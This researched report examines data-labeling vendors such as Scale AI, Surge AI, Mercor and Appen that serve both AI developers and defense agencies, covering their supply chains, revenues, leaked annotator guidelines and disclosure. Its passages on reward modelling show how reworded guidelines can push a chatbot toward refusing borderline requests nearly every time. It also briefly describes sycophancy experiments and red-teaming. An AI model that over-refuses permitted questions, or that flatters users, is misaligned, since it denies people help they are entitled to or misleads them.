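# Data-Labeling Vendors That Serve Both AI Labs and Defense Agencies: Influence, Conflicts and Oversight

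## What data-labeling vendors do and who pays them

A data-labeling vendor sells AI developers work that requires human judgment, such as labels, example answers, graded tasks or tests of a model. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write the training code and run the computers, but much of the material that teaches a model how to answer comes from annotators, whom a vendor recruits, instructs and pays. Annotators range from gig workers earning a few dollars an hour to lawyers and mathematicians. Some companies are dual-client vendors, meaning they also work for defense or intelligence agencies. One is Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to the makers of the most capable models and works for the US military.

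That position raises the question of how much a vendor's staff, instructions and grading criteria shape what a model does, and whether they make rival models more alike. It also creates possible conflicts of interest, because a vendor's clients may compete with one another, and a company that helps train models may also test them. A third question is whether a government or a large buyer could steer AI development by setting conditions on a few suppliers. The answers depend on what vendors sell and to whom, and the companies involved disclose little about either.

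### What a developer buys

Labels are the vendors' oldest product. An annotator outlines a stop sign in a photograph, marks an email as spam or transcribes a recording, and a model is trained to reproduce those answers. In 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of the vendor Mercor, recalls that any group of diligent people could do such work. Labels remain in demand, including in defense. The Next Web (2026) describes Scale's role at the Pentagon as data labeling and decision-support software.

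A chatbot's developer first puts a model through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing and code. Vendors play a small part in this stage because most of the text already exists, and annotators at most help clean or sort it. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. According to 硅星人Pro, most of the material that experts write for vendors goes into post-training, because the choices a lawyer makes when revising a contract, or an analyst makes when checking accounts, rarely appear in full on the public web.

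The simplest post-training product is the example answer. An annotator writes the reply a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. For preference data, the model produces two or more replies to the same question and an annotator picks the best one. The developer trains a separate reward model on many such choices to score replies no person has read, then uses those scores to adjust the main model. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

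A labeler who just picks the better answer doesn't record why it is better. For harder work, vendors therefore sell rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or another model can check one by one. People in the industry told 硅星人Pro that some tasks need forty or fifty criteria and a few need more than a hundred. UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, turned the judgments of doctors, lawyers and financiers into 3,213 test cases with about 22 criteria each.

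The most elaborate product is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model learns by trial and error. It has three parts: a task, a system for the model to operate, and a verifier that scores the result. Entering a few invoices into an expense system is an easy task because a program can check the dates and amounts. A harder one begins with a manager's request to arrange a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The vendor has to supply a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system, hide the host's name in the correspondence, and make the calendar update when the model acts. Everything must reset before the next attempt, and the data from each attempt must stay separate even though thousands may run at once. A program that only confirms that an email was sent will miss a wrong recipient or a forgotten attachment, so experts have to write criteria for those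 too.

Prices reflect the labor involved. Sellers in China quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record that includes a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of an office task. At the lower rates, an order for 10,000 records costs 10 to 30 million yuan. Mahapatra told 硅星人Pro that vendors design some datasets with a laboratory for its sole use and sell others to several customers, which spreads the cost. These shared datasets are the most direct way for one vendor's choices to enter several developers' models.

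Developers also buy tests shortly before release, and often after it. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, for instance by talking it into giving dangerous instructions. The encyclopedia entry *Scale AI* describes a red team at the company that has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government AI safety institutes. Evaluations are broader and measure what a model can do or how it behaves. In its own review of the previous year, Scale AI (2026) counted 15 new benchmarks and more than 450 published evaluations of over 50 models. The company therefore sells material for training models and also publishes scores that the public uses to compare them.

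Developers keep some of this work in-house. 硅星人Pro cites an insider's claim that nine in ten researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek do data-related work, and that teams waiting for computer time may label data themselves. Mercor, which has data to sell, estimates that leading laboratories have obtained only 2 to 5 percent of the data they will need.

### One order, from developer to annotator

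An order's path from client to worker is usually hidden, but the journalist Tatiana Dias traced one in Brazil. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a job for Meta, which needed people to check the accuracy of posts and advertisements, many of them about politics or the floods in Brazil. The work went to Appen, a vendor that runs a large online work platform, and Appen offered it to Brazilian workers at about $0.10 a post. They had to judge 40 posts an hour for $3.50 per completed hour, and some were never paid.

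Workers often asked ChatGPT to classify the posts for them because they had little time or guidance. As a result, some of the human judgments Meta had ordered came from a competitor's model. Dias asked both companies about training, pay and the purpose of the projects, and both declined to answer.

Other orders pass through more companies. According to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*, Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, has subsidiaries named Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid, so a worker may sign up with one of them and never see the parent's name. Vendors also buy from each other. Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?* reports that in early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then little more than an automated staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers. The developer's instructions on such an order pass through two companies before anyone acts on them.

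AI developers seldom disclose which data-labeling vendors they hire. Amazon, Google and Meta refused to do so in 2025, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies. When annotators have gone to court, Google and Meta have said that the vendor is the responsible employer. Amazon screens the vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technical controls and signed confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks working conditions.

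The vendor knows more about the labeling supply chain than anyone else because it receives the client's instructions, holds the finished work and knows whom it paid. Of the other parties, a subcontractor may know only the vendor that hired it.

Annotators generally know the task and the rate, but Dias found that job posts very often give the project a nickname and don't name the client, and that workers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement when they accept a task. A project called "Spoofy Doo", on the vendor Telus's platform, paid Egyptians $50 to film themselves in the style of security-camera footage. Dias could not find out who wanted the videos.

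Military work has gone through the same channels. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that Appen supplied a secretive US military unit called Big Safari, and that gig workers in Africa had contributed without knowing it. "They were secretive about the ultimate goal," said one person who had worked for Appen, as relayed by Dias. Annotators who don't know that their work is military cannot decline it on principle. The secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn, because published lists of a vendor's clients include only those that someone disclosed or uncovered.

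### How many vendors there are

Silva cites data from Crunchbase, a business database, that show almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labeling. SOMO searched press reports, union statements and company publications for the firms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It identified 30 intermediaries, 20 of them with headquarters in the United States. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

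Those three customers account for 48 business relationships among only 30 firms, so at least nine of the firms must serve two or more of the three. Shared suppliers are common even in this count, which SOMO considers probably incomplete. The count also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy heavily from vendors. It covers every kind of data work, from moderating posts to labeling road scenes, so it doesn't measure how many firms could write a hundred-point rubric for a legal task.

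Customers hold most of the bargaining power. Silva found that a single client can provide 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the client uses several vendors and can move work among them. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30 percent of its revenue and cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. Some customers are also part-owners. Meta holds 49 percent of Scale, and at least nine other data-work companies have taken money from one or more of the five technology companies.

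### The main firms and their clients

Scale AI is the clearest case of a vendor that serves both AI labs and defense agencies, because the evidence comes from the company itself. It says it sells data to leading AI laboratories and received two contracts in 2025, together worth nearly $200 million, from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported a larger contract in May 2026.

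Scale has been shifting toward government work. In September 2025 Jason Droege, then its chief executive, said the company was moving beyond labeling into applications and services, with a focus on government (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). The article lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, though Google's inclusion is doubtful because it announced in 2025 that it would cut ties with Scale. A Scale spokesperson said the company was still investing in the business.

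Scale AI told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024 (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Scale's own review mentions more than $1 billion in "new business", which presumably counts signed orders. The company's latest confirmed valuation is $29 billion, from Meta's purchase in June 2025. A Chinese newswire item of December 1, 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), still gave that figure.

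Appen probably also serves both AI labs and defense agencies, though the evidence is weaker. SOMO's mapping of public records links it to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but only one newsroom's investigation links it to the military.

Less is documented about Surge, partly because it took no outside investment in its early years and so had little reason to publish accounts. In a 2025 Forbes interview, its founder, Edwin Chen, put 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, and 硅星人Pro repeats that figure. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a July 2025 Reuters report that Surge had revenue above $1 billion and was seeking a valuation of $15 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025 and a possible valuation of $30 billion, without a clear source for either number. The encyclopedia entry on Surge lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and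 Anthropic as customers, but OpenAI may have left, as *Surge AI*, a page on the job site Simplify, states that it dropped the vendor.

Mercor is the best documented of the vendors on the AI side. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published on July 21, 2026, draws on the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation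 and buys Deeptune*.

On November 10, 2026, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists Mercor's customers as frontier laboratories, large technology companies, developers of open models, application companies and the Fortune 500. It mentions no defense agency, but this is weak evidence that Mercor serves none, given how Appen's military work came to light.

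Several other firms compete for similar orders, including Turing, Innodata, Snorkel AI and Invisible Technologies. Enabled Intelligence specializes in labeling for US defense and intelligence agencies. The table covers the vendors whose clients were best documented publicly as of early December 2026. "Not established" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Vendor | Reported AI clients | Reported defense clients | Latest revenue or valuation | Date and strength of evidence |
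|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta; OpenAI; Google (doubtful) | US Department of War | Just under $1 billion revenue in 2025; $29 billion valuation, June 2025 | Strong on defense and on AI work in general: Scale AI, early 2026. Weak on OpenAI and Google: Faisal, December 2026 |
| Appen | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia; Google until 2024 | Big Safari, a US military unit | Not established | Moderate on AI clients: SOMO's mapping, 2026. Moderate to weak on defense: one investigation, February 2026, through Dias |
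| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | Not established | $614 million gross revenue, first half of 2026; $20 billion valuation, November 2026 | Strong: company documents in The Information, July 2026, and Foody, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic; OpenAI (may have ended) | Not established | About $1.2 billion revenue in 2024 | Moderate on revenue: founder's interview, 2025. Weak on current clients: encyclopedia entry, March 2026 |
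| Telus | Google | Not established | Not established | Moderate: SOMO's mapping, through Dias, April 2026 |

The revenue figures do not all measure the same thing. Mercor's $614 million is gross revenue, the full amount that customers spent. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays from The Information's report that about two-thirds goes to contract annotators, which would leave Mercor roughly $200 million for the half-year. (茄子's article mistakes the 70 percent for growth over the first half of 2025.) Larger figures are annualized, meaning a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. Foody used that method for the June figure of more than $2 billion that Riley (2026) repeats in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, and the investment researchers at Sacra estimate $3 billion for the end of October. The November round included a purchase of employees'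 shares, and Mercor has not said how much of the $750 million was new capital for the company.

Mercor forecasts that the share of its revenue from makers of foundation models will fall below a third by 2030, as start-ups and large businesses buy more of the same services. 茄子 reports this forecast, citing The Information. Mercor's fundraising material already lists the bank Citi as a client.

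## How a vendor's work changes what a model does

A vendor seldom touches the model, but its decisions, such as how to word one rule, can still affect a chatbot's users. The rule influences annotators' choices, which affect the reward model and then the chatbot. Under common assumptions, a modest change to the rule can cause a large change in the chatbot's behavior.

### From a guideline to a refusal

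Suppose people ask a chatbot how burglars get into office buildings. The request is borderline because it could come from a novelist or a security guard as well as a burglar. The developer has its model write two answers, one that refuses and one that explains in general terms. Annotators read their guidelines and pick the better answer. The guidelines affect how often they pick the refusal.

To turn those choices into scores, reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to paired comparisons:

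P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The reward model's scores for the two answers are r_A and r_B. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

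When developers then train the chatbot on these scores, they also penalize it for moving far from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, because a model that chases the score alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the result for any one request is:

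π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer, π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving it, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The reward model's score for the answer is r(y), and exp is the exponential function. The developer sets β, a positive number. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model and gives the reward less influence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities must be scaled to add up to one.

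Suppose annotators prefer the refusal in 70 percent of comparisons, the reference model is equally likely to refuse or explain, and β is 0.5. The reward model fits those labels best when r_A − r_B equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847, where ln is the natural logarithm. The trained model is then exp(0.847/0.5), or about 5.4, times as likely to refuse as to explain, so it refuses about 84 percent of the time.

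Suppose someone rewords the guideline, perhaps by adding that annotators should treat questions about criminal methods as unsafe when in doubt, and the share of labels favoring refusal rises to 90 percent. The reward gap becomes ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, and the trained model is now 81 times as likely to refuse as to explain. Users who ask about burglars now get an explanation about one time in eighty, down from about one in six.

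These numbers also depend on β and the reference model. With β at 1, the refusal rates would equal the label shares, 70 and 90 percent. With β at 0.5 and a reference model that refused only 10 percent of the time, they would be about 38 and 90 percent. The developer chooses both settings, so it decides how strongly a vendor's labels count.

Real training is more complicated than this toy case. A real model can give countless answers, including many partial ones. One reward model also scores every kind of request, so labels on burglary questions shift its scores for questions about picking locks. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the theoretical optimum, and they combine this reward with others. The formula also gives the same result whether three in ten annotators always oppose refusing or every annotator opposes it 30% of the time, because the labels split 70 to 30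 in both cases.

Some developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons instead of using a separate reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about this kind of training, found that Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 were trained with this method, called direct preference optimization. The labels still influence the chatbot because the method has the same goal as training with a reward model.

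Experiments give stronger evidence that a vendor's work shapes the reward model than that it shapes the finished chatbot. Buyl and colleagues studied two public datasets of safety comparisons and measured which principles annotators favored when principles conflicted. Reward models trained on human choices came close to reproducing the annotators' priorities, but reinforcement learning did not reliably carry those priorities into the chatbot. Rewording the annotators' guidelines will therefore probably change the reward model, but the effect on the chatbot is much harder to predict.

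Vendors have some evidence that their data changes how models behave. *DAYJOB*, a page on Surge AI's blog from autumn 2026, summarizes an experiment with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Further training on a Surge dataset called GDP.pdf improved the model's results on GDPval, a test of office work, even on tasks that involved no PDFs. It also changed how the model gathered information and used tools. Surge has an interest in the result because it sells such data, but gains on tasks unlike the training material are what one would expect if models learn general habits from examples.

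### Rubrics and feedback from models

Because preference labels come without reasons, a reward model can pick up annotators' bad habits without anyone seeing which ones. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes rewards built from explicit rubrics instead. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. For the burglary question, one criterion might be whether the answer gives steps a burglar could follow, and another whether it answers the user's question. A developer that thinks its chatbot refuses too often can look up the weight on the first criterion and lower it.

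The paper tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Models evaluated the same text both after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. A penalty in the reward narrowed the gap between the two evaluations in all three models, including on types of text left out of training, but did not close it.

Rubrics shift discretion from the annotator who compares answers to the expert who writes the criteria. At Surge that expert often works for the vendor, whose specialists write both rubrics and verifiers, according to the investor profile *Surge AI*. *From Constitutions to Control* found that a reward model is less able to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric. The same limit applies to legitimate considerations that the rubric omits. For example, if the expert forgets that novelists also ask about burglary,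 annotators have little chance of correcting the omission.

Using feedback from a model adds a step between a vendor's work and the trained model's behavior. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them. Buyl and colleagues note Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle at a time from the list, so chance partly determines which principle applies to a given comparison. Human annotators don't make these comparisons, but vendors can still supply example answers and tests for other steps.

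Other methods mix the two kinds of feedback. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes one for teaching AI agents which personal information to withhold. Annotators chose between two answers, marked whether each leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, and explained their choice in their own words. In one version of the method, a language model used those explanations to score new answers to the same request. Each request had two to six annotators, and at least half had only two, so two people's explanations could guide the scoring of every later answer to that request.

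Language models are a poorer substitute for human annotators on controversial questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared different labeling methods with the original human labels. Language models working alone matched the human choice on 75 percent of uncontroversial questions and 63 percent of potentially controversial ones. When people helped curate the labels, the figures rose to 87 and 77 percent. Whether to refuse a borderline request is a controversial question, so a developer that replaces annotators with a model may get a noticeably different policy on such requests.

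### Where the vendor has discretion

Anyone who collects preference data has to decide which annotators to hire, what to tell them, how to check their work and what to do when they disagree. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of learning from human feedback, Coyne (2026) treats these as decisions for the system's designers. When a developer orders finished labels, the vendor makes some of these decisions.

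A vendor's work starts with recruiting annotators. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Chalkidis reports that 53 percent lived in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, and that three-quarters were under 35. The annotators for Anthropic's main 2022 dataset all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were White. Neither group resembled the world's chatbot users, and the two might well have split differently on the burglary question given the same instructions.

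Recruiting also determines whether annotators know enough to judge an answer. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints in full a Guardian article for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's Gemini. One rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. According to Android Authority, which relayed a TechCrunch report, the old rule asked raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters should instead judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

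When instructions are vague, the people who interpret them decide much of the policy. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing alarm, but annotators who put accuracy first will prefer a different reply than those who put reassurance first. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers answered their annotators' questions about such cases in a shared chat room. If a vendor's managers answer those questions instead, they decide how annotators should judge the hard cases.

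Vendors also write their own guidance. According to Anthropic, Surge drew up a list of websites that its workers could and couldn't use on a project for Anthropic. Such guidance can be as harmless as a worked example or a formatting reminder, but it can also decide a question that the client never considered.

The vendor also has to handle disagreements between raters. At GlobalLogic, raters whose scores differed met to reach a consensus, and one of them told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, said in the same article that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. The developer can't tell from the final label that anyone objected.

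A collector can also discard items on which annotators disagree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. This rule suits a test that needs clear answers, but in training data it can change a model about as much as a reworded guideline. In the table, which uses the burglary example again, three annotators independently judge each of many similar requests, each with a 70 percent chance of favoring refusal. The last column is calculated for an even starting point and β = 0.5.

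| What the vendor does | Delivered labels favoring refusal | Reward gap | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers every label | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Delivers the majority's choice for each request | 78% | 1.29 | 93% |
| Keeps only unanimous requests | 93% | 2.54 | 99% |
| Rewords the guideline and delivers every label | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |

The unanimity rule discards 63 percent of the requests. The reward model trained on the rest learns a much stronger preference than the annotators had, even though the instructions are the same.

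Vendors have a technical reason to remove disagreement from their labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that when a dataset mixed opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. Clear annotation protocols improved results on every benchmark it used. Consistent labels are therefore useful to a vendor's client, but producing them removes evidence that people disagree.

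Quality scores raise a similar difficulty, because a score based on agreement can't separate a careless worker from a careful one with an unusual opinion. In 2022, OpenAI marked down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a method that tracks people's past choices, estimates how attentive each person is, and trains only on labels from the attentive ones. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Scale kept spreadsheets that sorted workers into "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and that other files named people it had banned by mistake.

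### Whose judgment counts

Whether such filtering is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Annotators serving as an extension of the developer try to answer as its staff would, so the developer can overrule them freely. Those providing evidence know something the developer doesn't, either about a fact such as a drug dose or about what their community finds offensive. Those with authority get a say because of who they are, somewhat as jurors do, and the developer has reason to accept their verdict even when it disagrees.

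A developer that wants annotators to extend its own judgment should test recruits against its own answers and drop those who diverge. The same test would ruin a project meant to find out what a community thinks, because it removes people whose views differ from the developer's. Giving annotators authority has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer would have to consent to giving them that authority. Vendors mostly recruit for skill, price and availability, so ordinary labeling work gives annotators no authority in this sense.

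OpenAI openly chose extension for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences" and, by proxy, the company's. Anthropic's 2022 project was closer to evidence, since it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement. Coyne found that neither project followed its approach with full consistency. OpenAI also asked prospective labelers how well they could recognize speech sensitive to different groups, which treats them as having knowledge of their own. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which diluted their independent judgment.

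Coyne advises matching the role to the question. A developer may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal. It should ask people with the relevant knowledge about a dose of medicine, and consult community opinion on offensive lyrics. Coyne thinks representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on who won the 2020 US election. The burglary question doesn't fit a single role because it combines a factual question, how much a general explanation helps a burglar, with a value judgment about how much risk to accept for the novelist's sake.

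Coyne's account covers only designers and annotators. When a vendor comes between them, annotators may end up extending the vendor's idea of what the client wants. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents its annotators as independent while keeping control, so that blame for bad answers appears to pass to them. Blame could also appear to pass to a vendor, though the developer may really not know what guidance the vendor gave in its name.

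### Three sets of leaked instructions

Vendors normally keep their working documents confidential, but in the summer of 2025 reporters found three collections that Surge and Scale had left open to anyone with a link. These documents are the best public evidence of what annotators read.

According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge's 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" was for annotators deciding which chatbot answers to mark as unsafe, and was last updated on July 16, 2024. In the introduction, Surge said that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and warned annotators that they might be "overthinking it" if they found themselves marking acceptable answers as unsafe.

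Under one rule, which covers the burglary question almost exactly, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may explain in general terms how people do it. If annotators followed that rule, they would choose answer B in the worked example, and the 70 percent preference for refusal would shrink or reverse. Other rules banned instructions for making a 3D-printed gun and all medical advice, but allowed descriptions of how guns are manufactured and jokes about gay people that weren't insulting. Annotators were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. Futurism noted that the guidance barred chatbots from encouraging anything illegal, although laws differ from country to country.

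Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". The claim about its age is hard to reconcile with an update only a year before the article. The claim about internal research may be true, and Inc. did not tie the guidance to a particular client's project. The document shows that Surge wrote detailed policy on contested subjects, but it doesn't show that any developer trained a model on the resulting labels, or that Surge applied the same rules to several clients and so made their models more alike.

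The list of websites is more clearly connected to a client. Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that Surge's workers used while refining Anthropic's models, and Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, reproduced parts of its report. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 50 barred sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit and Stanford University, and says workers used the permitted ones when they wrote prompts and answers. Copyright alone can't account for the division, because many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content.

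Anthropic replied that a vendor had created the list "without our involvement", and that Anthropic had learned of it only that day and could not validate its contents. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reports this statement and adds that Surge declined to comment on who wrote the list. If Anthropic is right, the vendor set this policy on its own. The list's effect on Claude is unknown, because content from the barred sites could still have reached the model through pretraining and nobody has published a comparison of Claude with and without the data from this project.

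Scale's exposed files were far larger and mostly concerned its clients' own projects. Ticong recounts that Business Insider reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Files for Meta set standards for expressive speech and included labeled audio clips. Files for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered at least ten projects, one of which used 700 prompts to improve conversation on many topics.

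Some of the manuals still carried Google's branding, which suggests that Google supplied them or that Scale adapted Google's text, but Ticong's account doesn't establish who wrote each one. Google and xAI declined to comment, Meta did not respond, and Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. The files show what the clients wanted fixed in mid-2025 or earlier, but not which labels the clients accepted or whether those labels improved Bard.

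### Guidelines after political events

Developers sometimes revise annotators' guidelines soon after a political change. The best-documented case involves Apple and TransPerfect, a translation and data company whose Barcelona office had about 200 people annotating for Apple's AI. Politico compared the annotators' 2024 guidelines with a version from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the new version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics.

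MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) reports that mentions of Trump rose from three to eleven between the old and new versions of the annotator instructions. Both versions discussed a user who asks why Trump supporters are "so radical". The old version described the question as possible discrimination based on political affiliation. The new one told annotators to examine the word "radical" closely because it might seem inflammatory and could stereotype a whole group.

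Apple called claims that it had changed its approach or policy "completely false". TransPerfect's president said the company had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year and that none of them changed policy. AppleInsider also saw the revision as routine maintenance that Politico had turned into a political story. The timing fits either account. Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave toward Trump. Apple described the vendors' job as evaluating its models, so the new wording may never have entered training data.

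Google's guidelines also changed in early 2025, though no report ties that change to a political event. In April, GlobalLogic's raters received a document under which a chatbot could repeat a user's hate speech or sexual material without committing a safety violation, as long as it hadn't generated the material itself. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, told Bansal that the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its published rules for uses whose public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, such as art or education.

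Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" and are one of many measures of how well its systems work. Ratings can still matter indirectly. If a company releases the version that scores better, the raters' guidelines influence which model is released, even if no rating is used in training. Raters may also influence models more directly. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays an allegation, reported by Wired, that GlobalLogic used human raters to train Google's AI.

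In both cases the client changed the rules and the vendor passed them on. Outsiders can therefore first notice a shift in a developer's policy at a vendor's office, even if the vendor had no part in the decision. Any customer with views on what a model should refuse to do could use the same channel, including the Pentagon, which has drafted its own wording on refusals.

### What developers disclose

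Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their guidelines, but they now disclose less than they did in 2022. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, for answers to ten questions. These included who chose the model's objectives, how the company hired and prepared annotators, and whether it filtered their work. He graded the information from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever provided high-quality information, mainly in 2022 and 2023.

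All six model families aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. For half of them, no document stated who had chosen those aims, though Chalkidis thinks it was most likely the development team acting for the company. Instructions for handling conflicts between the aims were rare and differed between companies. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. If a prompt asked for burglary methods, an annotator could easily explain them under OpenAI's training rule and refuse under Meta's.

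Only OpenAI published its guidelines in full, for InstructGPT. Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots, and was the only one of the companies to release the comparisons used for a surveyed model, about 160,000 of them. The companies later published almost no details about recruitment. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentions several "data work platforms" that manage the workers but doesn't describe their guidance. Meta refers to human-generated data from "our vendors" in its document for Llama 4. In its document for GPT-5, OpenAI doesn't specify how it used human comparisons, or whether it used any.

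The survey covers models released up to August 2025, so later documents may be more detailed. Chalkidis suggests that secrecy only partly explains the decline. Companies shifted their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have had little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly trained on model-written material. Meta reported that models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data. That makes human labels a smaller share of the total, but readers can't tell from these documents how much influence the remaining labels have.

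### How much control developers keep

Vendors may well matter less than all this suggests, because developers write the specification, filter the vendor's work and can override it. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions for InstructGPT and tested recruits by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own. Chalkidis concludes that annotators have considerable discretion but that the developers' guidelines and onboarding heavily bias how they use it.

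Developers also have controls after the vendor delivers the data. For Llama 2, Meta used only example answers that content managers had checked by hand and approved. In 2022 Anthropic dropped comparisons in which annotators had only the weakest preference. It had collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, so it was also able to adjust the balance between them afterward. *From Constitutions to Control* suggests a stricter safeguard for rubrics, in which the labels may determine how much a criterion counts but can never turn a penalty into a bonus.

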